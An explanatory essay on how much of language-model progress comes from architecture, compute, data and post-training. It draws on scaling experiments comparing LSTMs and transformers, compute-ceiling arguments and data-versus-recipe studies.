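The exponents determine how fast the gap grows. To match the loss of a modern transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The ratio between the two budgets therefore grows as C^0.39. A hundredfold increase in C makes the ratio six times as large, compared with 2.3 times in the speech experiments.

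The retro and modern transformers have similar slopes (0.089 and 0.093), and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from one to the other as scale-invariant. If the difference in slopes is real, that gain would still double between 10^16 and 10^23 FLOP. The LSTM gap grows far more over the same range, by several hundredfold.

### Gains from individual components

Gundlach and colleagues measured the later changes separately by changing one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and recording the compute needed to reach a total loss of 5.3.

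| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of normalization | After each layer | Before each layer | 1.87 |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal (adds fixed wave patterns to the token vectors) | Rotary (rotates queries and keys according to position) | 1.44 |
| Activation function (the nonlinear step in the feed-forward network) | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
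| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05 |

The retro transformer keeps the newer optimizer, so its predicted difference from the modern transformer is the product of the other gains. That product is a 3.55-fold gain in efficiency, but the fitted curves show only a 1.33-fold gain. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain is 7.9-fold.

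Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with a comparison to cars. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Anyone who swapped the parts one at a time would exaggerate the importance of each. But the size of the shortfall depends on the method. With individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the gain from retro to modern is 2.7, much closer to 3.55, and the gain from LSTM to modern is 5.9.

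Each of these component gains is far smaller than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at larger compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that most of the measured progress came from one or two changes whose benefits grow with compute, and little of it from the many small improvements since 2017.

### From small networks to 2023 budgets

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves along the historical growth in compute. At 2017 compute budgets, the gap between the LSTM and the transformer is about 77-fold. They compare this with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, although the median estimate from that study's transformer term was 7.2-fold.

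For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues also had to account for a change in the recommended split of compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most additional compute for larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training data as C^0.27, where C is compute. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how much compute the older advice wasted. The waste is small for small models and grows with compute. They count the change in allocation separately because it is not architectural, and they call a retro transformer with the old allocation a "Kaplan transformer".

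At 2023 budgets, the total gain over an LSTM is 3,360-fold:

- The switch from an LSTM to a Kaplan transformer contributes 352-fold.
- The better balance between parameters and data contributes 3.7-fold.
- Everything else contributes about 2.6-fold, most of it from mixture-of-experts layers, for which they took a twofold gain from the literature.

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer makes up 72 percent of the total, and the transformer and the rebalancing together make up 88 percent. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with about 20 percent of algorithmic gains.

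The first version of the study gave a larger total, 6,930-fold by 2023, of which 89 percent came from scale-dependent changes. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still has that figure. The revision halved the total but barely changed the scale-dependent share. The first version also reported smaller gaps at the two loss levels, 6.3-fold and 26-fold, and its largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters instead of 20.5 million.

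The 3,360-fold total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues left out tokenizers and better data, for which they cite gains of 1.68-fold and at most threefold. Including both, with the full threefold gain from data, would bring the total to about 17,000-fold. That is close to the extrapolated gain but supports it only weakly, because the 22,000-fold figure is so uncertain.

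### Progress relative to what?

When gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference model. This is why Gundlach and colleagues found exponential progress for mixture-of-experts transformers when they compared them with LSTMs, but not when they compared them with dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The fitted slopes account for the exponential growth. If compute (C) grows 4.1-fold a year, a gap that grows as C^0.39 widens by about 70 percent a year without any new inventions. This is close to the 63 percent in the first version of the study.

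Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates the effect using the figures from the first version. Between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing along its historical path, the efficiency gain over an LSTM reached 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have reached only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Even the 155-fold gain comes almost entirely from replacing the LSTM.

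The finding of no progress against dense transformers assumes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts layers, which may be too low. Forethought points to two later studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. In both, the gain increased with compute, though at different rates. If either is right, developers have found at least one more change whose value grows with scale.

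### The transformer's share on each estimate

With the same million-fold growth in compute, the statistical estimate from Ho and colleagues and the extrapolation from Gundlach and colleagues give the transformer very different shares of total progress:

| | Statistical estimate | Extrapolated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gain from all algorithms | 22,000 | 3,360 |
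| Gain from the transformer | 7.2 | 352 |
| Growth in effective compute, in powers of ten | 10.34 | 9.53 |
| The transformer's part, in powers of ten | 0.86 | 2.55 |
| The transformer's share | 8% | 27% |

Physical compute is the largest factor in both columns, at 58 percent and 63 percent. The columns differ mainly in how they divide the rest.

The 22,000-fold gain and the million-fold growth in compute cover 2014 to 2023, while the experiments cover changes from 2017 on. Restricting the comparison to 2017 to 2023, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, raises the two shares to about 13 percent and 35 percent.

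The 27 percent figure also depends on how credit is divided. The transformer's gain was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and grew afterward only because developers used more compute. Crediting the transformer with its initial gain, and compute with the later increase, would lower the transformer's share to 20 percent. However, the 352-fold figure applies to transformers with a poor balance between parameters and data. With the balance corrected, the same architecture is about 1,300 times as efficient as an LSTM, which would raise its share to 33 percent. Arithmetic alone cannot determine which share is correct, because the transformer and the extra compute produced the later increase together.

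### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments stop at around 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget in the calculation must be roughly 10^22 FLOP, because the rebalancing formula gives a 3.7-fold gain at that budget. This is typical of notable models at the time and far below the largest training runs. The calculation therefore extrapolates the transformer's curve by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM's by about eight. The LSTM's extrapolation is longer because matching the 2023 model would take an LSTM more than 10^25 FLOP, far more than anyone has used to train one.

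In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho described the first version as "heroically extrapolating" and noted that the scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Ho found the argument plausible but did not want to rely too heavily on one paper. Gundlach had told Ho that the experiments were small because of a shortage of compute.

The quality of the LSTM baseline matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues found that removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, an improvement of that size takes about eight times as much compute, which is as large as the entire gap between LSTM and transformer at the easier loss level. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes. Their transformer's exponent of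 about 0.09 agrees with other published work, but they found very little research on LSTM scaling to compare their LSTM results with.

They also made their LSTM wider but not deeper, whereas they scaled the transformer in both directions. They did train two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size and had a shallower slope. This supports using one layer in small networks, but it doesn't show that one layer is best at 10^25 FLOP. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did best with one layer for every 256 units of width, so a network ten times as wide should have ten times as many layers. If depth matters more in large LSTMs, the one-layer curve exaggerates the transformer's advantage.

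During training, error corrections traveled back through only 32 tokens of the LSTM's input at a time, which gave it little help in learning to remember older words and probably increased the transformer's measured advantage. The short texts, only 128 tokens long, probably reduced that advantage, because LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens. The baseline also excludes newer recurrent designs, some of which scale much better than the LSTM.

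Other evidence on whether architecture changes scaling exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that changing the architecture left the exponents almost unchanged. In the speech experiments, the transformer's exponent was larger than the LSTM's, but only by 18 percent, compared with 39 percent in the language experiments.

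For the revised version, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the slopes. When they made the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger and kept the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain in 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they instead kept the power laws' coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, but the altered curves no longer matched the measured losses. Varying the irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 had much less effect. In all these tests, the transformer and the rebalancing made up most of the gain.

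If only the transformer's part of the total varies, the range from 485 to 35,860 corresponds to a transformer share of 20 to 34 percent of the growth in effective compute. If the gap in language was 29-fold at the harder loss level but grew from there only as fast as in speech, the transformer's gain at 2023 budgets would be about 60-fold, and its share would again be about 20 percent. The share would fall to 8 percent only if the gap hardly grew beyond the range of the experiments, or if the LSTM baseline were several times less efficient than a well-tuned one.

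## The view that architecture made large-scale training possible

A compute-equivalent gain, whether 7-fold or 352-fold, measures how much less compute a new design needs for the same result. Some researchers think this measure leaves out most of what architecture contributed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author Han argue that model research has mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. As developers use more parameters, longer texts, longer runs and more chips, the corrections that travel back through the network explode or vanish, memory and bandwidth run out, or training becomes too slow to finish.

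Patel and Han argue that mixture-of-experts layers, sparse attention, better placement of normalization, and software such as FlashAttention (which computes attention while moving less data to and from memory) pushed these limits back. They compare the result to a container ship, which may be no faster than a sailboat but carries far more cargo. Their experiment measured compute savings in small models, so it does not test this claim.

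An efficiency multiplier reduces the compute needed to reach a given result, while an enabling contribution lets a training run use compute that earlier designs would have wasted.

### A ceiling on useful compute

Suppose each architecture has a ceiling, C_max, which is the largest budget it can use productively. Compute beyond the ceiling changes nothing. The power law for loss then becomes:

L − E = k / min(C, C_max)^a

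A new architecture can lower k, raise a or raise C_max. Experiments below the old ceiling can detect only the first two.

In an invented example, c is compute in units of 10^18 FLOP. The old design's loss above the floor is 2 × c^−0.10, up to a ceiling of c = 1,000. The new design is twice as efficient, so its loss above the floor is 2 × (2c)^−0.10, and its ceiling is c = 10,000,000.

| Compute c | Old design: loss above floor | New design: loss above floor | Compute the old design needs to match the new one |
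|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.59 | 1.48 | 20 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 1.18 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.59 | No amount is enough |
| 10,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | No amount is enough |

A laboratory that compares the designs at c = 10 or c = 100 will correctly measure a twofold gain but miss the 10,000-fold rise in the ceiling.

Suppose developers move from the old design at c = 1,000 to the new one at c = 10,000,000, and the loss above the floor falls by 0.63, from 1.00 to 0.37. Architecture's share of this progress is 7, 55 or 100 percent, depending on the method. On a logarithmic scale, its twofold gain is 7 percent of the growth in effective compute. Its share of the fall in loss is 100 percent if we compare the result with what the old design would have achieved, because the extra compute would not have improved the old design at all. Without the extra compute, the new design would have lowered the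 loss by only 0.07. The Shapley value averages these two contributions, 0.63 and 0.07, and gives architecture 55 percent of the improvement.

Real ceilings are probably less sharp. A ceiling can appear because a larger network learns no better than a smaller one, or because a training run takes too long to finish.

### Deeper networks that trained worse

Image-recognition researchers met the first kind of ceiling when they added layers to their networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained "plain" convolutional networks with 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The deeper network did twice as much arithmetic per image but made more errors. It also made more errors on the images it had trained on, which rules out overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). Tripling the number of training steps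 did not solve the problem.

A 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one must exist, because one could copy the 18-layer network and have the other 16 layers pass their input along unchanged. But the optimizer failed to find any solution that good.

He and colleagues made it easier to find by adding shortcuts, now known as residual or skip connections. In a residual network, a small group of layers computes a change, F(x), and the network adds this to the group's input x:

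y = F(x) + x

If the best thing for the group to do is nothing, training only has to push F toward zero. The basic shortcut has no parameters and adds almost no arithmetic, so the plain and residual networks were otherwise the same. Their error rates on images held out from training were:

| | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

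At 18 layers, the shortcuts sped up early training but hardly affected the final error. At 34 layers, they lowered the final error by 3.5 percentage points. Residual networks kept improving up to 152 layers, where the error was 21.43 percent. On a smaller set of images, a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60 percent, compared with 6.43 percent for a residual network of the same depth.

Shortcuts did not remove every limit on depth. A residual network with 1,202 layers learned its training images almost perfectly but did worse on new ones than the 110-layer network, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that training error can also increase with depth. In simplified networks, going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training error by 3.54 without shortcuts and by 1.51 with them.

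A limit on depth also restricts developers less than a limit on compute would, because they can make the network wider instead. Kaplan and colleagues found that depth has little effect on the loss of a transformer of fixed size, so a limit on depth might waste less compute in language models than the image results suggest.

### Normalization, initialization and a way around shortcuts

Depth can make it hard for a network even to start learning, because changes in the signal compound from layer to layer. Over 100 layers, a signal that grows by 10 percent per layer becomes almost 14,000 times as large, while one that shrinks by 10 percent per layer falls to less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size. Normalizing between layers and choosing the starting weights carefully keep the signal in a workable range, and He and colleagues credited both with letting networks of tens of layers start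 learning.

The original transformer has a shortcut and a normalization step around every attention and feed-forward step. Attention needs the shortcuts for an additional reason. Its output is a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and many rounds of averaging would make the vectors so alike that the network could no longer tell the positions apart. A shortcut counteracts this by adding each position's own vector back in.

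Theorists concluded in 2021 that deep transformers could not avoid this collapse without shortcuts. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train them with neither shortcuts nor normalization. The researchers adjusted the starting values and the attention formula so that vectors at different positions stayed distinct through all the layers. These networks needed about five times as many training steps as standard transformers to reach the same training loss. With shortcuts restored but normalization still left out, they trained as fast as standard transformers.

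Because the workaround also makes training possible, the component that seemed essential instead provides a roughly fivefold efficiency gain. Whether a component is indispensable therefore depends on what else researchers know how to do at the time. Some of the credit also belongs to the training recipe rather than the architecture, since the recipe includes the choice of starting values.

### Keeping the chips busy

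The second kind of ceiling depends on time. The arithmetic that a run can complete is:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that chips achieve during training. If one architecture reaches 40 percent utilization and another reaches 5 percent, the first can use eight times as much compute on the same chips in the same time. Comparing how many FLOP each needs to reach a given loss would miss this difference.

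*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that longer texts give a transformer more work to do in parallel, which helps keep the chips busy. Sanderson and colleagues call this parallelism the transformer's key benefit. Yet their general formula for compute multiplies active parameters by training steps, so it doesn't account for time when chips are idle. They acknowledge a similar difficulty with mixture-of-experts layers, which need little arithmetic per token but a lot of memory and communication between chips.

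Vaswani and colleagues needed only 12 hours to train the smaller version of the original transformer and 3.5 days to train the larger one, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They estimated FLOP by multiplying training time by the number of processors and by an assumed speed for each type of processor, so their figures count time a processor spent waiting as arithmetic. By this measure, the smaller transformer beat the recurrent system GNMT at English-to-German translation with about a seventh of the FLOP. Because the estimates include waiting time, this saving may already reflect some of the benefit of parallelism.

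Recurrent networks were slow to train partly because of their software. In *Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (2016) wrote that training times were rising to weeks or even months. They made training about ten times faster than with a simple implementation by running more of each network's operations in parallel.

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, but ordinary software fetches them from the chip's main memory each time. *FlashRNN* (Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter, 2024) kept the weights in the chip's fastest memory for the whole text and ran up to 50 times faster than a basic version in PyTorch, a common programming library. That baseline was weak, since optimized software for LSTMs already existed, but the result shows how much speed can change while the architecture stays the same. The network still has to process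 the text one step at a time.

### How sequential steps limit a training run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how time limits the training of transformers and similar networks. Developers can divide the work within a layer among many chips, but each layer needs the output of the previous one, and each parameter update has to follow the previous update.

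Their simplified network has L blocks with two matrix multiplications each. One update takes at least 4L multiplications in sequence, because the computation passes forward and then backward through every block. Each multiplication takes some minimum time t_L, however many chips are available. If the run has D training tokens and uses b tokens per update, it needs D/b updates and lasts at least:

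t_train ≥ 4 · L · t_L · D / b

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed 100 blocks, 4 million tokens per update, a minimum time of 9 microseconds and 20 training tokens per parameter. Under these assumptions, the largest model that could be trained in three months would have about 4 × 10^14 parameters and require about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. They estimated that utilization would start to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Both figures are far above the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4.

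The same reasoning gives a rough ceiling for recurrent networks. Suppose every layer must process a 1,000-token text in order. Chips can stagger the work, starting the second layer on the first token while the first layer handles the second token. The longest chain of dependent blocks then grows from 100 to about 1,100, which shrinks the largest model 11-fold and the largest run 121-fold, to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If all the texts were 100,000 tokens long, the limit would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used. An update of 4 million tokens would also contain only 40 such texts, so the chips would have little work at each step.

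By this calculation, sequential delays alone would not have prevented any training run so far that used texts of 1,000 tokens, but they could have prevented the largest runs on very long texts.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also compared ways to raise the limit on how large a transformer training run can be before utilization falls. Better connections between chips might allow runs up to a hundred times larger. Changes to the models and their training could raise the limit much further, because it grows with the square of the ratio of tokens per update to layers. Developers would have to use more tokens per update or build wider networks with fewer layers. Under an optimistic assumption about the number of tokens per update, the limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

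### Sutskever's ages of research and scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and co-founder of OpenAI, gave a historical version of the enabling view in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He called the period from roughly 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the period from roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the second period, companies could invest at low risk because they had a recipe that reliably turned more compute and data into better models. He expected a return to research, "just with big computers".

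On this account, researchers had to find the right architecture before companies could scale it, and finding it took little compute. According to Sutskever, no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 graphics processors, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Patel pointed out that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Researchers therefore learned the architecture's value partly by scaling it.

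Compute also grew about fourfold a year during the age of research, so the division into ages describes what researchers focused on better than it describes the growth of compute. According to the technology news site The Decoder (2025), Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. Kaplan's 2026 statement about algorithmic progress fits the predicted return to research.

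Sutskever also gave the value function as an example of a plain efficiency multiplier. A value function estimates how well a model is doing partway through a task, so training doesn't have to wait for the final result. Sutskever expects it to be useful but thinks models could learn the same things without it, only more slowly.

### A ceiling or a steeper curve?

A skeptic can object that an enabling contribution is just a gain that grows with scale. In the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, LSTMs keep improving and never reach a ceiling that more compute could not overcome. At 2023 budgets, they need 352 times as much compute to match transformers, but compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, so developers could have closed that gap in a little over four years.

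The two possibilities are hard to tell apart in small experiments, because a slowly flattening curve looks much like a shallow power law. The data that Ho and colleagues collected from published results are barely enough to distinguish fixed scaling exponents from changing ones, so they are probably not enough to detect a ceiling.

Supporters of the enabling view can reply that, for anyone with a deadline, a large enough gain has the same effect as a ceiling. No laboratory in 2023 could have multiplied its largest training budget by 352. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the ceiling depend on budgets and dates as well as architecture.

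### Architecture, engineering or chips

Even where a ceiling is real, architecture may not be the only thing that raised it. FlashAttention, one of Patel and Han's examples, computes the same attention function as ordinary software, so it leaves the architecture unchanged. The transformer's parallelism is useful only because graphics processors can do thousands of operations at once.

Engineering has limits of its own, however. Faster software shortens each step of an LSTM but cannot remove the dependence of one step on the last. That takes a change to the network's equations, which Martin and Cundy (2017), in *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, made in the same year that the transformer appeared. They used recurrences in which the new state is a linear function of the old one:

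h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + x_t

Two such steps combine into a single step of the same form:

h_t = (a_t · a_(t−1)) · h_(t−2) + (a_t · x_(t−1) + x_t)

A computer can combine neighboring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so 1,000 steps take roughly 10 to 20 rounds. This does not work for an LSTM because its gates depend nonlinearly on the previous hidden state. Martin and Cundy sped up several recurrent designs by up to nine times and trained an LSTM-like network on an artificial task that required remembering information for a million steps.

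This result supports the claim that architecture can raise the time ceiling, but weakens the claim that only the transformer could do so. It does not show that linear recurrences would have learned language as well as the transformer did.

### Whether the claim can be measured

Another objection is that "enabling" merely renames the interaction between two factors. If good results require both a new architecture and large compute, the numbers fit the claim that the architecture enabled the compute as well as they fit the reverse.

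The ceiling model predicts that the old design will stop improving as its budget grows. Kaiming He and colleagues tested this for depth in 2015. Their plain networks got worse with more layers, and longer training didn't help. To test the transformer's contribution in a similar way, researchers would train LSTMs far beyond the 10^17 FLOP where Gundlach and colleagues stopped, using the best available recipe and software, and record both loss and elapsed time. If the loss leveled off, the LSTM would have a learning ceiling. If the loss kept falling but the runs became impossibly long, it would have a time ceiling. If neither happened, the transformer's contribution would be an efficiency gain, however large. For now, the case for a time ceiling on long texts is stronger than the case for a learning ceiling, because LSTMs have to process text one step at a time, while no one has yet tested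 for a learning ceiling at large scale.

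## The view that data and training methods mattered more

Studies of algorithmic progress usually measure how much models have improved, subtract the effect of compute, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge objected that much of that remainder comes from better training data. Millidge thought few algorithmic changes of the previous three years had made much difference. The main exception was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even that depended on having the right problems.

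Millidge's clearest example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. Qwen3 performs far better, although its architecture and training setup are practically the same. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Alibaba also used large amounts of synthetic data (text that other models generate) for Qwen3, including mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's data set was also bigger and training on more tokens takes more compute.

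Improvements in data are easy to overlook, Millidge argued, because no laboratory releases a GPT-4-sized model trained on GPT-3's data. Spending on data gives some indication of the improvement. Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labeling companies, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as Millidge could tell. Millidge wrote from experience and presented no detailed evidence, but proposed testing the claim by training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each year, with the same compute.

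Anson Ho reached a similar view in the Epoch AI essay on software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the gain and scale-dependent changes for much of the rest, but isn't sure that the numbers add up.

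### What it costs to match GPT-2

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) roughly estimated the size of each part of the gain. His test case is nanochat, a small language model from OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimated that training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for 32 chips running for a week at $8 per chip-hour. Training nanochat takes three hours on eight newer chips and costs $73.

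The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggested this breakdown, to which the last column adds each factor's share on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms (architecture, optimizer and similar) | 5 | 25% |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
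| Total | 600 | 100% |

Excluding hardware improvements, the saving is 100-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 45 percent of this and learning algorithms for 35 percent, or about fivefold. Architecture's share is smaller than 35 percent because learning algorithms also include optimizers.

Only the hardware factor rests on an outside estimate, which is that the computation a dollar buys grows about 30 percent a year. Byrnes guessed the others to see whether a plausible set could reach 600. Swapping the algorithms factor with the data factor would give the same total. The guess about data has some basis, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on a carefully filtered collection of educational text, which should help on tests of knowledge.

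For language models in general, Byrnes thinks learning-algorithm changes since 2018 have brought less than a tenfold gain, about 30 percent a year, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. Mixture-of-experts layers might account for a threefold gain, the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined for less than 1.5-fold, and changes they did not examine for perhaps twofold. The estimate leaves out methods for handling long texts, which are probably very important but hard to express as a saving. It also excludes hardware-specific software, which can bring large savings over a careless first version, but those savings cannot keep compounding because chips cannot exceed 100 percent utilization.

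Byrnes first put the gain at three- to fivefold, then raised the estimate to tenfold after comments from readers. One reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, pointed out that Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 specialized experts per layer, eight of which work on each token, and compresses the keys and values that attention stores. However, the number of untested innovations is weak evidence of their combined effect, because gains from separate changes can overlap.

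### Seven years of models crossed with seven years of data

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public data set and one published model recipe, meaning an architecture together with its training recipe. The model recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and differ in position encoding, normalization, activation function, optimizer, starting values and learning-rate schedule.

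The data sets begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection drawn from the whole web and filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text will improve performance.

Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they varied the number of parameters to find the best split between model size and training tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens. They adjusted the learning rate, but not all of the other settings.

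Patel and Han compared the models using OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Comparing loss would have been unfair because the models were trained on different kinds of text. They then calculated how much less compute a newer recipe or data set needed to reach the same OLMES score.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data brought a 12.0-fold gain and better model recipes a 3.7-fold gain. These measured gains are fairly close to Byrnes's guesses of 8-fold and 5-fold for nanochat.

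Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. Adding an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. The remaining 12 percent includes noise, since they trained each combination only once. They concluded that data and models contribute mostly independently.

The compute savings overlap more than this suggests. If the two savings were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold. But moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 saved only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gains in score can add up even when compute savings don't multiply, because the compute needed to gain a point on the test varies with the score.

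Because the two gains overlap, data's share of the combined gain depends on which change comes first. Assuming both separate gains are measured from the 2019 starting point, changing the data first brings a 12-fold gain, which the new recipe multiplies by only about 1.25. Changing the recipe first brings a 3.7-fold gain, which the new data multiplies by about four. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 percent of the combined gain in the first case and 52 percent in the second, so it contributes more than the recipe either way, but possibly only slightly more.

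Patel and Han warned that their result may not hold for large models. A small network has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may learn more from a bigger, dirtier collection than from many passes through a small, clean one. Some architectural changes also matter mainly in large networks or on long texts, and others make a model cheaper to run but not to train. The experiment would not detect any of these effects, nor would it show whether model research made larger training runs workable.

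Other limits could have made data look less important than it is. Most of the data sets are subsets of the same web crawl. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, text written by paid experts, or newly acquired sources, all of which laboratories now spend heavily on.

Since GPT-2 was already a transformer, the 3.7-fold gain does not measure the effect of switching from recurrent networks. At small scale, the experiment supports Millidge's claim about recent years, but the transformer could still have been the most important change of the previous decade.

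### Better scores at the same loss

Another argument against crediting either architecture or raw scale comes from post-training, the training done after the main run. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the usual division of labor, in which pretraining, the main run where a model learns to predict text, gives it knowledge and post-training teaches it to use that knowledge.

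In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that laboratories use loss to set shared limits on AI development. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's figures and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

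The news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic compiles from many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. On the index, o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o without any improvement in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

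Equal losses suggest that these models began from similar base networks. If so, a new architecture explains little of the difference. Compute may still have contributed, because reinforcement learning also uses it. The scores are only roughly comparable because, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the index results come from different evaluation setups.

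The timing of progress also suggests that post-training mattered. The loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

The blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the capabilities of OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI.

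Pretraining progress has since sped up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The reason is unclear. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the drop extra compute could explain, but better data and better architecture would still be hard to tell apart. The test text is code, so a developer could lower the loss by putting more code in the training data. Mowshowitz also says that a change of tokenizer and the small amount of test text could have distorted the results.

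### What Kaplan's statement covers

Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities is worth taking seriously because Anthropic can see its own training runs. But "algorithmic progress" often includes better data and reinforcement learning, so his statement is not specifically about architecture. The gain in the Sonnet comparison did not come from better text prediction.

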